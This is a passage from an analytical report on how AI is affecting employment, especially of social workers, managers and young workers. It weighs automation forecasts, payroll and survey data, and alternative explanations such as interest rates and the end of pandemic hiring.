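Low-risk occupations did best, as Frey and Osborne predicted, but the pattern is weak. The averages count every occupation equally, so a few tiny ones have a large effect on them. Employment of models (people who pose for photographs) rose by 131%, and without them the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as the moderate-risk average. Employment of prosthodontists, a small dental specialty, grew by 55% and pulled up the low-risk average. The typical low-risk occupation hardly grew, and half of low-risk occupations shrank.

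Frey and Osborne's predictions were most accurate for clerical work and selling by phone. They gave telemarketers a 0.99 probability of automation, and employment fell by 51%. Employment of proofreaders, rated 0.84, fell by a third. The predictions were less accurate for manual work. Employment grew by 5% for roofers, rated 0.90, and by 28% for drivers of forklifts and similar vehicles, rated 0.93.

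The Copilot scores predicted job changes less well on their own. Total employment in the high-scoring occupations grew by 4%, from about 8.3 million jobs to 8.6 million, while employment in the low-scoring ones fell by 1%. Wages rose by about 22% in the first group and 25% in the second. Consumer prices rose by about 23% over the same period, so real pay hardly changed in either group.

The two forecasts work somewhat better together. The median change in employment was −7% for the 15 occupations with both a high Frey and Osborne risk and a high Copilot score, −2% for the 21 with only a high Frey and Osborne risk, and −1% for the 12 with only a high Copilot score. Employment grew in all four occupations that were low on both. The sample is small, the period includes the pandemic, and AI models in 2024 were much weaker than they are now.

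Social workers and general managers are not among the 70 occupations, because neither had an extreme Copilot score. The closest occupations included are management analysts, who advise managers, and first-line supervisors of firefighters, whose numbers grew by 35%. The paper therefore has no result for community and social service, and almost none for management.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

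The newest evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used anonymized monthly records, up to June 2026, of 3.5 to 5 million US employees from the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou's exposure scores, using the GPT-4 ratings.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. This leaves young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

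The gap in young workers' employment comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. It is widest in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. Young workers' employment has not fallen in the same way in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them with a task.

Social workers are in the middle fifth of occupations by exposure, along with managers of social services and administrative services managers. Young workers' employment grew about as fast in that fifth as in the least exposed one. The difference was 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 8. This does not fit Erdil's forecast that AI will reach management early, or any large difference between management and social work. But hardly anyone manages other people at 24, so the ages at which the gap appears are the least informative for managers.

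Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much each occupation relies on tacit knowledge, using the experience and on-the-job training it requires and activities such as resolving conflicts and coaching others. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that scored higher, even after the researchers controlled for education. The tacit knowledge explanation predicts this pattern for experienced managers and social workers, though the researchers warn that their result doesn't show what caused it.

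### Interest rates, the pandemic and earlier recessions

AI is not the only possible cause. US interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also raises a problem of timing, since the decline it reports began before ChatGPT's release.

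Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the main alternatives:

- Controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at 18 percentage points. But the sensitivity measure is based on changes in interest rates before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss effects on office work.
- The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic and have since lost 30. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the first 13 points of that loss, but not the other 17.
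- Controlling for the share of workers with degrees cut the gap from 18 points to 9. This could mean that something else is hurting young graduates, such as disrupted schooling. It could also mean that AI is replacing what universities teach, in which case the control removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government records to compare the recent change with earlier downturns. By late 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to other industries and to workers aged 35 to 44. The same comparison gives a fall of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and about 18% for 2008–09. Relative employment of young people in office jobs seems to fall whenever employers stop hiring, so the size of the recent fall can't show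 that AI caused it.

In the earlier recessions, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but this time they did not. The recent gap is outside the normal range for periods without a recession. A recession-sized loss for young workers outside a recession needs some explanation. AI is a reasonable candidate, but Meng and Chen could not rule out interest rates as the cause.

Meng and Chen also checked the government's monthly household survey, and found almost no gap up to June 2025 but a gap of about 12% between July 2025 and September 2026. That timing fits AI better than interest rates as an explanation, because models were improving quickly by then. But when they gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight, the gap shrank to about 2% and could easily be due to chance.

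The sources differ most on education, health and public administration, where many social workers are employed. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in these sectors grew 7 points more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it grew about 25 points faster between 2022 and 2024. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents may explain about half of those 25 points. The payroll sample also has limited coverage of these sectors, with only 1.5% of its jobs in public administration.

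*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, compared with the roughly 33.4 million expected from growth between 2005 and 2019, according to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to people never being hired, and they name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes besides AI.

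April 2023 was probably close to the peak of that hiring, which makes the decline since then look larger. The decline fits Moravec's paradox, since office work has done worse than everything else. But "white-collar" covers managers, social workers and payroll clerks, so the total can't show which of them AI affected first.

### Official figures for the two occupations

Official figures show growth in both occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 710,000 social workers in 2019 and 810,000 in 2024. It projects that their number will grow by about 6% from 2024 to 2034, compared with about 4% for top executives, a group that includes general managers, and 3% for all occupations.

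Changes in managers' employment are harder to interpret. The Bureau's survey of employers found about 2.4 million general and operations managers in 2019 and about 3.5 million in 2023. An increase of nearly half in four years is hard to believe, and changes in how the Bureau classifies jobs and makes its estimates probably account for much of it. The Bureau warns that the survey is not designed for comparisons over time. That warning also applies to Broady and colleagues' results, which rely on the same survey.

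In *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) also project growth in management. They expect management, healthcare and construction to account for much of the growth in US employment over the next decade, and the decline to be mainly in office support, retail and sales, and transport and logistics. They estimate that around 11 million workers may have to change occupation, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how quickly employers adopt the technology.

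These projections are consistent with Erdil's claim that AI will do much of the work while people keep the jobs, because employment figures would look the same whether a manager wrote the annual plan or only approved one written by a model. They do contradict a simpler reading of Erdil's forecast, in which management employment shrinks early.

Standard labour statistics are also poor at capturing jobs that new technology creates, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up*. Someone who now supervises forty AI agents and no people may still appear in them as an operations manager.

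### What is left when some tasks go

Knowing exactly which tasks machines will learn would not be enough to predict what happens to a job. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations that computers began to automate at about the same time. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose 39% and their employment fell 32%, while inventory clerks' wages fell 13% and their employment rose 175%.

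Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the kind of tasks computers took over. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do that work, so those who could were paid more. Scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, leaving inventory clerks with mostly counting and stocking. Because more people were able to do the job, employers hired more clerks and paid them less.

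In a study of 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, an occupation's wages rose by 18% when the expertise it required rose by one standard deviation. Employment in these occupations tended to fall, because higher requirements shrink the pool of people who qualify.

If Erdil is right and AI takes over planning, pricing and financial analysis, the parts of management that take the longest training, managers will be left with running meetings, settling quarrels and keeping people informed. If many more people can do that work well, there may be more managers on lower pay. If AI takes over only the schedules and routine reports, managers' pay should rise and their numbers should fall.

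Writing up visits is presumably one of a social worker's simpler tasks, so transcription tools should raise the level of expertise the job requires. If models also draft the assessments, agencies might send less qualified staff to do the visits. But Autor and Thompson point out that the same task can be expert in one job and simple in another. Newly qualified social workers may learn to make assessments by writing them.

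Their measure of expertise may suit social work badly. It rates a task as expert if its description uses rare, specialized words and as generic if it uses common ones. Telling a mother that her children are not coming home tonight takes skill, but the task can be described in common words. Much of the skill in management and social work is tacit, so a measure based on vocabulary will tend to miss it.

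Tasks can also move between jobs. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) reports that in Chinese job advertisements, occupations are shrinking faster than the tasks they contain, possibly because employers drop a job title and give its remaining work to someone else. A supervisor whose assistant's job disappears may end up with more paperwork, even if a model now writes most of it.

### Demand, budgets and the wish for a human

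When AI makes work cheaper, customers may buy more of it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of bank tellers, whose numbers grew after banks installed cash machines, although the job changed. If a tool lets each worker handle 25% more cases, an employer with the same number of cases needs 20% fewer workers (1/1.25 = 0.8). To keep all its workers, the employer needs 25% more cases.

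A private firm can get those extra cases by lowering its prices. A council doesn't sell child protection, so its caseload depends on need and its staffing on its budget. Most places have plenty of unmet need, but it leads to paid work only if politicians fund it. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an adviser to three US presidents, proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving, education and public services. Under that plan, gains from automating other jobs would fund more social workers.

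Demand for managers depends on how many people there are to manage. If a bank hires a third fewer graduates, it will eventually need fewer team leaders, even if AI can't do anything a team leader does. Managers of software testers are therefore more at risk than managers of care homes, although their O\*NET tasks may look alike. None of the exposure indices would reflect this, because they are based on what each worker does and not on whom they supervise.

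Some jobs also survive because people want a person to do them. Chess was among the first of Moravec's examples that machines mastered, yet audiences still follow human players. That preference probably protects therapists whose clients choose and pay them. The families that child protection workers visit usually have no choice, but courts and voters decide whether a machine may remove a child, and they are likely to insist on a person for longer than the families' own wishes would require. Managers have less protection, since staff who dislike taking orders from software can do little except resign. The evidence on preferences is mixed. Most of the job applicants in the Philippines chose the AI interviewer, but sales staff did worse when they learned that their feedback came from a machine.

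### How much slow adoption matters

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan argues that new AI abilities usually spread as slowly as self-driving cars did. If so, Narayanan thinks, there is less need to forecast whether AI will be able to do the work of lawyers or plumbers next, because governments and workers can wait to see what it can do and still have time to prepare.

This holds up well for decisions that require an organisation or a law to change. Child protection has had risk scores for ten years, and people still make the decisions. Driverless cars needed permits, maps and a fleet, and an AI head of department would need a board willing to take responsibility for it.

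The argument that technology changes jobs slowly holds up less well for tools that one person can start using right away. Transcription tools spread through British councils within a few years. Hiring can change even faster, because an employer who expects AI to do a junior's work next year may not recruit a junior this year. If AI caused much of the employment gap among young workers, the effect appeared in less than four years, and part of it may reflect what employers expected AI to do.

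Forecasts also matter more to people who have to commit early. Someone who starts a three-year social work degree in 2027 will qualify in 2030 and may work until the 2070s. A government that can change its rules every year can reasonably wait to see how the technology spreads, but waiting is not much help to that student.
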